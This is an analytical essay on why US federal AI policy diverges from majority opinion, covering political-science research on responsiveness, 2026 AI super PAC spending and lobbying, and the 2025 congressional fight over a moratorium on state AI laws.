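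In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state on 39 policies in eight areas, including health care and law enforcement. States were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it, but state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, and more often on prominent issues. Hare and Monogan later updated the figures for seven of the questions, on immigration and health, and found that the mismatch had shrunk between 2008 and 2014. They also found that these seven differ from the other 32, so the improvement may not extend to other subjects.

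In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page reviewed earlier research and reported that federal policy agrees with majority opinion roughly two-thirds of the time. Majorities that want a change get their way much less often. In Gilens and Page's own data, narrow majorities in favour of a change got it within four years about 30 per cent of the time, and majorities of 80 per cent got it only about 43 per cent of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this to the many points at which American institutions let somebody block a proposal.

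By that standard, it would be normal for Congress not to pass a testing law for frontier models. About two-thirds of voters preferred required testing to voluntary testing in June 2026, and most proposals with similar support fail. It is also too early to count the proposal as a failure, since the same four-year window would run until June 2030, though most of the changes Gilens and Page recorded came within two years.

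Trump's cancellation of Biden's reporting duty is a different case because the government made a change that most people may not have wanted. Bashir (2015) re-examined Gilens and Page's data and calculated that changes favoured by neither average nor affluent Americans still happened 23 per cent of the time. The cancellation was therefore less typical than a stalled bill, but not unheard of. This comparison may still exaggerate how unusual it was, since Trump didn't need Congress to cancel an executive order.

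### Whose opinion policy follows

Gilens and Page are best known for the stronger claim that average citizens have little or no independent influence on federal policy. If they are right, public opinion on AI could change a great deal without affecting policy.

Their evidence comes from 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants estimated support for each change at the 50th percentile of income, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. They then checked news reports and government records to see whether each change happened within four years.

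To measure organised interests, Gilens took the groups that *Fortune* magazine had ranked as most powerful in Washington, added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and recorded which side each took. The index is:

Net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same count for groups opposed. The logarithms make the eleventh group on a side matter less than the second. With five groups strongly opposed and none in favour, the index is ln 1 − ln 6, or about −1.8.

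Gilens and Page first used each measure alone to predict whether a policy changed, and then used all three together.

| Estimated effect on policy change | Alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Organised interests | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The 0.03 for average citizens is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the other two measures held neutral, a policy change had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens favoured it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent when support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 per cent. It was 16 per cent when five interest groups were strongly opposed and 47 per cent when interest groups were strongly supportive. Business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business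 groups took part in a typical dispute.

Average citizens still got their way fairly often, because they usually wanted what the affluent wanted. Gilens and Page called this "democracy by coincidence".

That agreement is also the main weakness of the study. Across the 1,779 questions, support among the two income groups has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When two groups nearly always agree, it is very hard to tell which one a politician is following. Gilens and Page attributed part of the correlation to survey error, and correcting for that error lowered the correlation to 0.78. Enns found that the results are sensitive to the size of this correction, which he thinks is "almost certainly inflated".

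In *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used a simpler test, counting who won when the two groups disagreed. Majorities of the middle and the rich were on the same side of 1,594 proposals, or 89.6 per cent. In the other 185 cases, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87, a difference that chance could easily produce. Changes that only the rich favoured passed 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for changes that only the middle favoured. That is an advantage for the rich, but a much smaller one than the estimates of 0.76 for the rich and 0.03 for the middle seem to imply.

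Bashir counted the same 185 disagreements and reached the same result. But he was wrong to conclude from a simulation that Gilens and Page's method would often give an estimate near zero when the true influence was substantial. To make the simulated data resemble the original, he kept only about one dataset in 20, and those happened to have unusually weak links between average opinion and policy. Without that filter, and without another step that shrank the effects, the misleading result appears less than 1 per cent of the time.

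Enns's newest criticism concerns Gilens's earlier method of studying only policies where support from two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. The rich liked one set of these policies more than the poor did, and the other set less. Within each set, policies with more support were more likely to pass, but the set that the rich liked more passed at a higher rate. Because Gilens pooled the two sets, policy seemed to follow the rich more closely and the poor hardly at all. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within separate sets of data disappears or reverses when they are combined.

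Enns then compared interest groups with the public as a whole, without dividing it by income. On a common scale, the estimated effect was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant. He can't rule out that politicians and the public were both reacting to something else. Still, his result fits most older research better than a finding that the public has no influence.

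Gilens and Enns had argued over an earlier version of this in 2015. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, rejected the idea that it is enough for the middle class to get what it wants by agreeing with the rich. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that giving middle-income people the same success rate as the affluent, on the proposals Gilens had singled out, would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades. That is a fair measure of the past, but it offers little assurance about a new issue on which the two groups might disagree.

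Voters' party may matter more than their income in determining whose opinions senators follow. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent, partly because it paid too little attention to partisan bias. On AI, though, senators who followed their own party's voters would support compulsory testing, since most Republican voters favoured it too.

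The most important limitation for AI policy is who counts as "affluent". Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The opinions of people at that income can't stand in for those of a billionaire who owns an AI company. Gilens and Page suspected that the truly wealthy accounted for much of the influence they detected, but their data can't confirm it. Enns and his opponents both found that organised interests matter, which makes this the least disputed finding.

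### The public as a thermostat

All these studies treat opinion as the cause and policy as the effect. Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), looked at the opposite direction. He compared the public to a thermostat, which signals for more heat when a room is colder than the setting and stops when the room is warm enough. In symbols:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy that people want, P is the amount they have, and R is their demand for more. Pollsters usually measure R, because they ask whether the government is doing too much or too little. R can rise either because people want more or because the government has done less.

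Five hypothetical people rate how strictly the government should regulate AI on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8, which average 5, and the actual level is 4. Three of the five would tell a pollster that there is too little regulation. The table compares two things that could happen next.

| | At the start | The government cuts rules | People want stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
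| Preferred levels | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 5, 8, 9, 10 |
| Actual level | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average demand for more (R) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Share saying "too little" | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The poll result is the same in the middle and last columns, even though everyone changed their mind in the last column and no one did in the middle one.

Most polls that ask whether the government has done enough about AI can't separate these explanations. A pollster would have to ask about one specific policy, such as requiring developers to report the results of dangerous-capability tests, in the same words before and after the rules changed. If support for that requirement held steady while more people answered "too little", the cut would be the more likely cause of the increase. It would also help to ask whether respondents knew about the cut, because people who hadn't heard of it could hardly be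 reacting to it. The best test would come after the government added rules. If people are reacting to policy, demand for more rules should then fall, even among those who still approve of the new ones.

The thermostatic model may not apply well to frontier AI. Wlezien expected it to hold where policy is clearly defined and salient, and he tested it on government spending, which people can at least imagine going up or down. In the Niskanen Center interview *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Wlezien and his colleague Stuart Soroka explain that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of where policy is heading. Biden's reporting requirement got little coverage compared with a tax or a war, and few people probably noticed when it ended.

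In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner also limit the thermostat to partisan issues. They argue that opinion follows other patterns on issues that don't divide the parties or where society's values are shifting over the long term. AI was only starting to divide the parties in 2026. If it becomes a partisan issue, the thermostat should fit it better, and if Democrats then win power and regulate AI, public demand for more regulation could fall as they do so.

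### Quiet and noisy issues

Businesses can get the policies they want without public support when the public isn't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Takeovers can cost thousands of people their jobs, but voters rarely pay attention to the rules on them. Parties therefore had little to gain from taking up the issue, and organised managers generally got the rules they wanted.

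Culpepper called this quiet politics. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his summary of the argument: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". An issue becomes noisy when many voters take a strong and lasting interest in it, which gives politicians a reason to defy business. His example was executive pay, the subject of his chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*.

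He traced managers' influence to their superior lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, and explicitly not to campaign donations. Deference is understandable on technical subjects, where a legislator may honestly believe that the company knows best. Testing frontier models is highly technical, and the companies employ most of the people who understand it.

Culpepper's four countries did not include the United States, where campaigns cost far more, so donations may matter more there than he found. Ten years later, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) concluded that quiet politics had persisted despite the rise of populism. Gilens and Page's data can't settle how far his argument applies to America, because they include only proposals that pollsters asked about in national surveys. The data omit rules too obscure for such surveys, on which Culpepper would expect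 business to do best.

Among AI issues, data centres had become noisy by November 2026, while the details of testing rules were still mostly quiet. A serious accident or a well-funded campaign could make frontier testing a noisy issue too, but companies have an obvious interest in keeping it technical.

### When presidents follow opinion

Much of the dominance policy came from the president rather than Congress, so research on legislators covers only part of it. Brandice Canes-Wrone's *Who Leads Whom?* (2006) explains when a president who thinks a popular policy is a mistake has reason to follow opinion anyway. Early in his term, he can do what he thinks best because voters will have seen the results by the time they judge him. Close to an election, they won't have seen the results and will judge him by whether he did what they wanted, so he is more tempted to follow opinion.

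Presidents are also most tempted to follow public opinion when their approval ratings are neither very high nor very low. A very popular president can defy the public and still win reelection, while a very unpopular one may lose even if he gives in, so he may as well gamble on being proved right. Canes-Wrone and Kenneth Shotts tested these ideas in 2004 by comparing presidents' budget proposals with polls on spending. Presidents followed opinion more closely when an election was near, when their approval was around average, and on issues that people knew from everyday life.

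This suggests that Trump had little personal reason to follow public opinion on frontier AI in 2026. He can't run for president again, his approval was low, and few voters have daily experience of safety testing. He did have a party to protect in the midterms, which gave him a weaker reason to follow opinion. The theory also depends on results taking time to appear. If an AI system had caused a disaster before the election, voters could have judged his policy by its results.

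### Whether politicians know what voters want

Politicians who want to follow majority opinion can misjudge what it is. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 and compared their guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates from polls. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, and Republicans overestimated it most. One likely reason is that Republican voters were especially likely to contact their legislators, so politicians heard from an unrepresentative group.

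In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional staff to estimate their constituents' support for several national policies and found similar errors. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors, and many staff assumed that constituents shared their views.

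It isn't clear which way this bias would run on AI. The issues in both studies had familiar liberal and conservative sides, whereas Republican voters and a Republican White House disagreed about testing. If staff misjudge opinion because of whom they talk to, they would probably underestimate support for safety rules, since AI companies have far more lobbyists than worried voters do. But by 2026 there were also many national polls on AI that any office could have looked up.

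### Predictions for AI

None of these studies covers AI, and Gilens's survey questions stop in 2002. Each still implies a testable prediction about AI policy.

1. **Lax and Phillips:** states where more people support AI safety rules should be more likely to pass them, though many states with clear majorities will have none. The prediction fails if passage has nothing to do with opinion in the state. Support is high nearly everywhere, so researchers would need precise estimates to tell.
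2. **Gilens and Page, and Enns:** compulsory federal testing should be much likelier if large companies support it or are split than if they unite against it. A law passed over their nearly united opposition would count against this.
3. **Wlezien:** if the government adopts compulsory testing and the news covers it widely, fewer people should say that it does too little about AI, while support for testing itself holds steady. If just as many people still say "too little", the thermostat isn't working on this issue.
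4. **Culpepper:** AI companies should lose more often on data centres than on technical rules for frontier models, and should lose ground on those rules when an incident draws sustained public attention. Equal success on both would contradict him.
5. **Canes-Wrone:** any move by Trump towards majority opinion should come before the November 2026 midterms, and on familiar issues before unfamiliar ones. A turn to compulsory testing after the midterms, with his approval still low, would need another explanation.
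6. **Broockman and Skovron, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues:** congressional offices should underestimate their constituents' support for testing, and some should change position when they see the real figure. If their guesses are accurate, ignorance of public opinion can't explain the gap.

Several of these theories predict that little will happen on frontier testing, so that outcome alone won't show whether the cause was company lobbying, public inattention or a president with no election to face. The timing of any change, and which companies opposed it, will be more informative. A move towards the majority's position wouldn't prove that officials were responding to public opinion either. They might require testing because a security incident frightened them, and could have done so whatever the public thought.

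## Lobbying, campaign money and officials' own beliefs as explanations of the gap

AI companies and investors spent heavily on politics in 2025 and 2026, several people from the technology industry held posts in the administration, and Trump and his officials say they believe in their policy. Any of these could help explain why federal policy differs from majority opinion. Their effects are hard to separate because the same person, such as a venture capitalist, may donate to a campaign, take a government job and think China is about to overtake America.

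### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws.

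Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's campaign-money tracker, lists the network's Democratic arm, Think Big; its Republican arm, American Mission; and Building the Future, a late addition that supports candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

Four people supplied nearly all of the $75.1 million that the lead committee had reported raising by late November 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The network has announced larger sums, including more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be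 pledges, or gifts to Build American AI that nobody has to report.

Public First, which supports stronger AI safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Its parent, Public First Action, is also a non-profit that can keep its donors secret. By its own count, Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

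The best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026), and another $20 million in July. Citation Needed's *Public First* also lists about $3.2 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its employees gave directly to the super PACs. Employees of OpenAI and Google also contributed, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so people at OpenAI gave money to both sides.

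Neither network's funding is easy to trace. Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its February gift to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out. Yet the non-profit had passed about $23 million to its two party arms by the end of September. If the same condition covers Anthropic's July gift, that money came from donors the public can't identify.

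The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, has filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) accusing the super PACs Think Big and American Mission of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spend their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

### How the candidates fared

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, as Stan reported from White's tracker. Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules, spent $37.3 million of that in 50 races. Public First's party arms had spent about $26.4 million by 1 December, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The side opposed to strict rules therefore spent more, but not overwhelmingly more.

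The table shows the largest contest for each network and several smaller ones.

| Race | What the network spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: $15.0m for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: $8.2m against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $1.0m for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques won the nomination, then lost |
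| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $0.6m against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $0.5m for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout won the nomination, then lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $0.3m for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI, which made him an obvious target. His supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, but he still lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million, yet the winner, Micah Lasher, was also a Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A legislator in another state might instead conclude that writing an AI bill can bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

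In South Carolina, Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The result is weak evidence that AI money had become a liability, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that night and Graham might have lost even without the industry's help. Republicans also lost Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas, although *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that AI groups had spent only $171,000 in Iowa and $81,000 in Kansas. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including some whom Public First had supported for favouring safeguards.

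A high win rate would also have been weak evidence of influence, because a super PAC can raise its rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Leading the Future copied its model from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. With the safer races included, it could report winning more than 90 per cent of its races.

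Leading the Future also preferred safe seats in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The campaign-finance and industry observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, though a group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to support likely winners in any year. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

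### What campaign money can and can't explain

Leading the Future can't have caused the dominance policy, because it launched a month after the Action Plan, the last of the policy's three main texts. The network's money could have helped keep the policy in place afterwards, most plausibly by discouraging Congress from passing its own rules.

Donors may have influenced Trump in other ways. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traces more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal recipients in the 2026 cycle and credits $42 million of it to Trump, more than to any other politician. He can't run again, so the money presumably went to committees that support him. The same sources gave $23.8 million to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, which shows that some of them wanted things from Washington unrelated to AI. Money given during the 2026 cycle may also have been a reward for a policy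 the donors already liked.

It is hard to infer influence from donations because donors prefer politicians who agree with them, so money and policy would go together even if no donation ever changed anyone's mind. Similarly, an $8 million campaign against a candidate doesn't prove that anyone in Congress voted differently as a result.

It would suggest influence if Leading the Future funded or threatened half of a group of legislators who supported compulsory testing of frontier models, and only that half dropped its support. The explanation would be much weaker if legislators whom the network had ignored were just as likely to oppose testing. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing a Democrat and nothing opposing Republicans, which already counts against a simple version of the explanation, because Republicans who wanted AI rules had not yet seen the network punish a member of their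 own party.

Lawmakers may have feared Leading the Future anyway. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and such fear doesn't show up in spending records. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank after the election. Money held back as a threat could influence more votes than money spent on advertisements. This possibility makes the campaign-money explanation harder to disprove, which is also a reason to be more cautious about accepting it.

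### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying gets less attention than election spending but involves more money. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. AI super PACs spent much less than that on congressional races in the whole 2026 cycle. Lobbying firms' earnings from AI-related work reached a record $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, 38 per cent more than a year earlier, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

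Fortune (2026) reported that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86. Anthropic and OpenAI, the laboratories best known for frontier models, still spend much less than Meta. Quartz (2026) put Anthropic's lobbying at $1.97 million and OpenAI's at $1.2 million in the second quarter, both company records. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, from taxes to children's safety.

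These figures fit Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, but not all of this spending is pressure against safety rules, because the total includes both companies that want more rules and companies that want fewer. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the main subjects of the company's lobbying. Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department as well as members of Congress.

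Lobbying can also be a response to the threat of regulation. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of stricter rules. High spending may be a sign of weakness if companies lobby hardest when they expect to lose.

A better test would be to look at what officials decided. Gilens and Page's findings imply that compulsory testing should be harder to stop once the industry is divided, as it was by 2026. If the administration still refused such testing as firmly as before, lobbying would explain the refusal poorly.

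### Investors and executives near the president

Besides lobbying from outside, the technology industry had former executives and investors inside the administration. Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Vance both came from venture capital. Kratsios, the science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models. Sriram Krishnan, who became a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later gave $50 million to Leading the Future.

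These documented ties show that people with industry experience were in a position to shape policy. The claim that they changed what Trump would otherwise have chosen is an inference, since a president who already wanted few rules would naturally hire people who agreed with him.

Similarity between a policy's text and what companies asked for doesn't prove that lobbying shaped it. Americans for Responsible Innovation also found several of its proposals in the Action Plan, and officials may have taken them from the group or thought of them independently. Drafts, emails and meeting records would be better evidence, particularly if they showed an official changing a passage after a company objected to it.

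In September 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly asked the government to regulate them, and Trump refused. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) described the leaders as practically begging for help in restraining their own product. Access to the president alone can't easily explain the refusal, because these leaders should have had plenty of it.

A narrower version of the explanation is that Trump listened to investors in many AI companies, chip makers and builders of data centres, who don't all want what the leading laboratories want. This may be true, but anyone who argues it has to specify whose access mattered, and the argument should be rejected if Trump also went against those people. The administration partly did so when it wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips, because such controls reduce American chip makers' sales.

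Officials also had an economic reason to protect the industry, regardless of any personal ties to it. Spending on data centres and computing equipment contributed much of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although equipment imports offset part of that contribution. By the end of that year, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500's value. A sharp fall in their share prices would have reduced many people's retirement savings.

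Trump made a version of this argument in August 2026, when he wrote that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". A politician who reasons this way may think he is serving voters' higher priority. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Zapler cites, 48 per cent said the cost of living would matter most to their midterm vote.

The wish to protect economic growth explains officials' support for data centres better than it explains their preference for voluntary testing. A company could run required tests and still build everything it had planned, unless the tests led officials to delay a model for a long time. If investors weren't worried about a testing rule and officials still opposed it, fear of a slump couldn't be the main reason.

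### Officials who think the public is wrong

Officials who believe the race argument have a principled reason to disregard polls. They would consider a cautious majority mistaken and think a leader should do what is right and let people judge the results. Donors to Leading the Future also cite the race argument to explain their spending, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The donors may have persuaded officials of it, or the two groups may have come to believe it independently.

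On 14 September 2026, after the company leaders' appeal, Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and alleged "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll published that month found that 57 per cent of Americans gave him poor marks for his handling of AI, up 7 points since March, while 23 per cent approved. Only 11 per cent wanted a data centre in their community.

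When Axios reported on Trump's unpopular positions, a White House spokesperson didn't dispute the polls but said the president's instincts had "always been grounded in putting American workers, businesses, and communities first" and had brought in trillions of dollars of investment. This is close to an open defence of governing without following public opinion.

Zapler also observed that the worse Trump's ratings get, the more he insists that people agree with him. A leader who knows he is in the minority and one who thinks the polls are wrong may adopt the same policy, but the second might change course if he came to believe the polls. Research suggests that politicians commonly misjudge their constituents' views, though a president has more polling available than a state legislator does.

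Trump's record on other issues is some of the best evidence that the gap doesn't come only from AI money. He kept his tariffs although only a third of adults approved of how he handled them, and he went to war with Iran against public opinion. AI companies had no obvious reason to want either, so he could well defy public opinion on AI without the industry's money.

However, Trump's calling something a hoax is a poor guide to how firmly he will hold a position. He called the controversy over the Jeffrey Epstein files a Democratic hoax and resisted releasing documents, then reversed himself.

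It is also hard to tell from speeches whether officials are sincere, because one who believed in the AI race and one who only wanted to please donors would give the same speech. But an official who sincerely thought the danger was small should become more willing to require tests after a serious incident, even if donors objected. One who changed position only when an election approached or a donor changed position was probably not acting on a belief about risk. Private messages showing that officials feared a catastrophe while publicly dismissing it would be more direct evidence of insincerity.

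### The claim that worry is manufactured

Others have made more careful versions of Trump's conspiracy claim. Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic had "helped seed a growing AI panic in Congress". James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the newspaper that companies gain from regulation because it hinders their competitors. In the Washington Examiner article *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) makes the related argument that big business created AI regulation and so has no need to capture it.

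Some evidence supports this. Anthropic gave $40 million, and its employees funded super PACs. The commercial motive is plausible enough to justify checking what Anthropic proposes. But Leading the Future's donors also have a financial motive, so dismissing one side's arguments on that ground would mean dismissing the other's too.

The claim does not explain public opinion, because the public's concern predates the spending. Pew's polls show that concern about AI was already widespread in 2023, and that most people feared weak regulation by August 2024. Public First formed more than a year after that, and Anthropic first gave it money in February 2026. About 57 per cent of what Public First's party arms spent on elections went to a single Democratic primary in New York City, so the spending is unlikely to have had much effect on national opinion.

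Other groups campaigned on AI risk before 2025, so the dates don't rule out the possibility that earlier campaigns raised public concern. The claim may also be truer of Congress than of the public, since lobbyists mostly talk to legislators. To test whether the advertising raised public concern, researchers could compare places where Public First ran advertisements with similar places where it didn't, before and after the campaign. If worry rose equally in both, the advertisements probably didn't cause the increase.

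### Low trust in government as a regulator

Officials who prefer voluntary schemes can also cite the public's doubts about government as a regulator. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports a survey of 2,036 Americans in August and September 2025. Only 35 per cent trusted the federal government to provide effective AI governance, while 50 per cent trusted technology companies and 56 per cent trusted independent experts. More than 75 per cent still supported guardrails in areas such as cyberattacks, privacy and human oversight.

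Fathom favours independent oversight, and its respondents were friendlier to AI than those in most polls. Slightly more of them were excited than concerned, while Pew found far more concern than excitement at about the same time. That may help explain why half of Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies, while most of Pew's did not. The low figure for trust in government is more believable because Pew found a similar result under both Biden and Trump.

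Distrust of this kind lets an administration answer a demand for safety with an agreement between companies and a government testing office, and say it has acted without creating a bureaucracy. Most people won't know whether the companies could have refused. An official can't conclude from a poll in which 70 per cent want "regulation" that such an agreement would be unpopular.

But the government can require a test without carrying it out. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government testing to be required rather than voluntary, so low trust in government doesn't seem to make people want companies to decide for themselves. An administration that worried mainly about incompetent officials could require frontier developers to hire independent testers, as listed companies must hire outside auditors. The Action Plan contained no such requirement. Officials who were offered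 this option and still rejected it would have to give a reason other than public distrust of government.

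## A first test of constraint: the attempts to block state AI laws

If public opinion constrains federal AI policy at all, the effect should be easiest to see when the administration wanted something unpopular and needed votes in Congress to get it. Preemption, which means overriding state AI laws, met both conditions. Its supporters tried to put it in a budget bill in spring 2025 and in a defence bill that autumn. Trump then pursued it by executive order in December.

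### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. One provision would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*. Because the provision covered enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws as well as new ones, without putting federal rules in their place.

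Supporters used a budget bill because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans had 53. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule each provision must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws has no such effect, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million for AI and broadband.

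The condition created new opponents. Advocacy groups warned that it could put at risk all $42 billion of BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband in places without it (Axios, 2025). This gave senators with no opinion on AI a reason to worry about rural internet connections.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. But Axios (2025) reported that states would have had to show that the exempted laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In a letter, 130 organisations argued that this condition could still block the children's safety laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Blackburn withdrew from the compromise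 when Cruz wouldn't remove the condition.

She then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to delete it, and senators had little to gain by defending it on the record once it was certain to lose. With every Democrat opposed, four Republican votes were enough to remove it, and two Republicans, Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, were already sponsoring the amendment.

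### What voters thought of it

Most polls on the moratorium came from organisations that had taken a side. Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology, led a coalition of 77 groups against it and hired Echelon Insights to poll 1,022 voters as the House was voting (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank whose scholars had criticised the provision, ran a YouGov poll of 763 people who voted in 2024 (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*). On the other side, the technology industry's trade group TechNet paid Morning Consult to question 2,065 registered voters for its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

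| Sponsor and date | What respondents judged | Result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59 oppose, 25 support |
| TechNet, June 2025 | "A single national development policy" or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71 national, 29 state |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55 oppose, 18 support, 27 unsure |
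| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Adding a block on state AI regulation to a military spending bill | 57 oppose, 19 support, 24 unsure |

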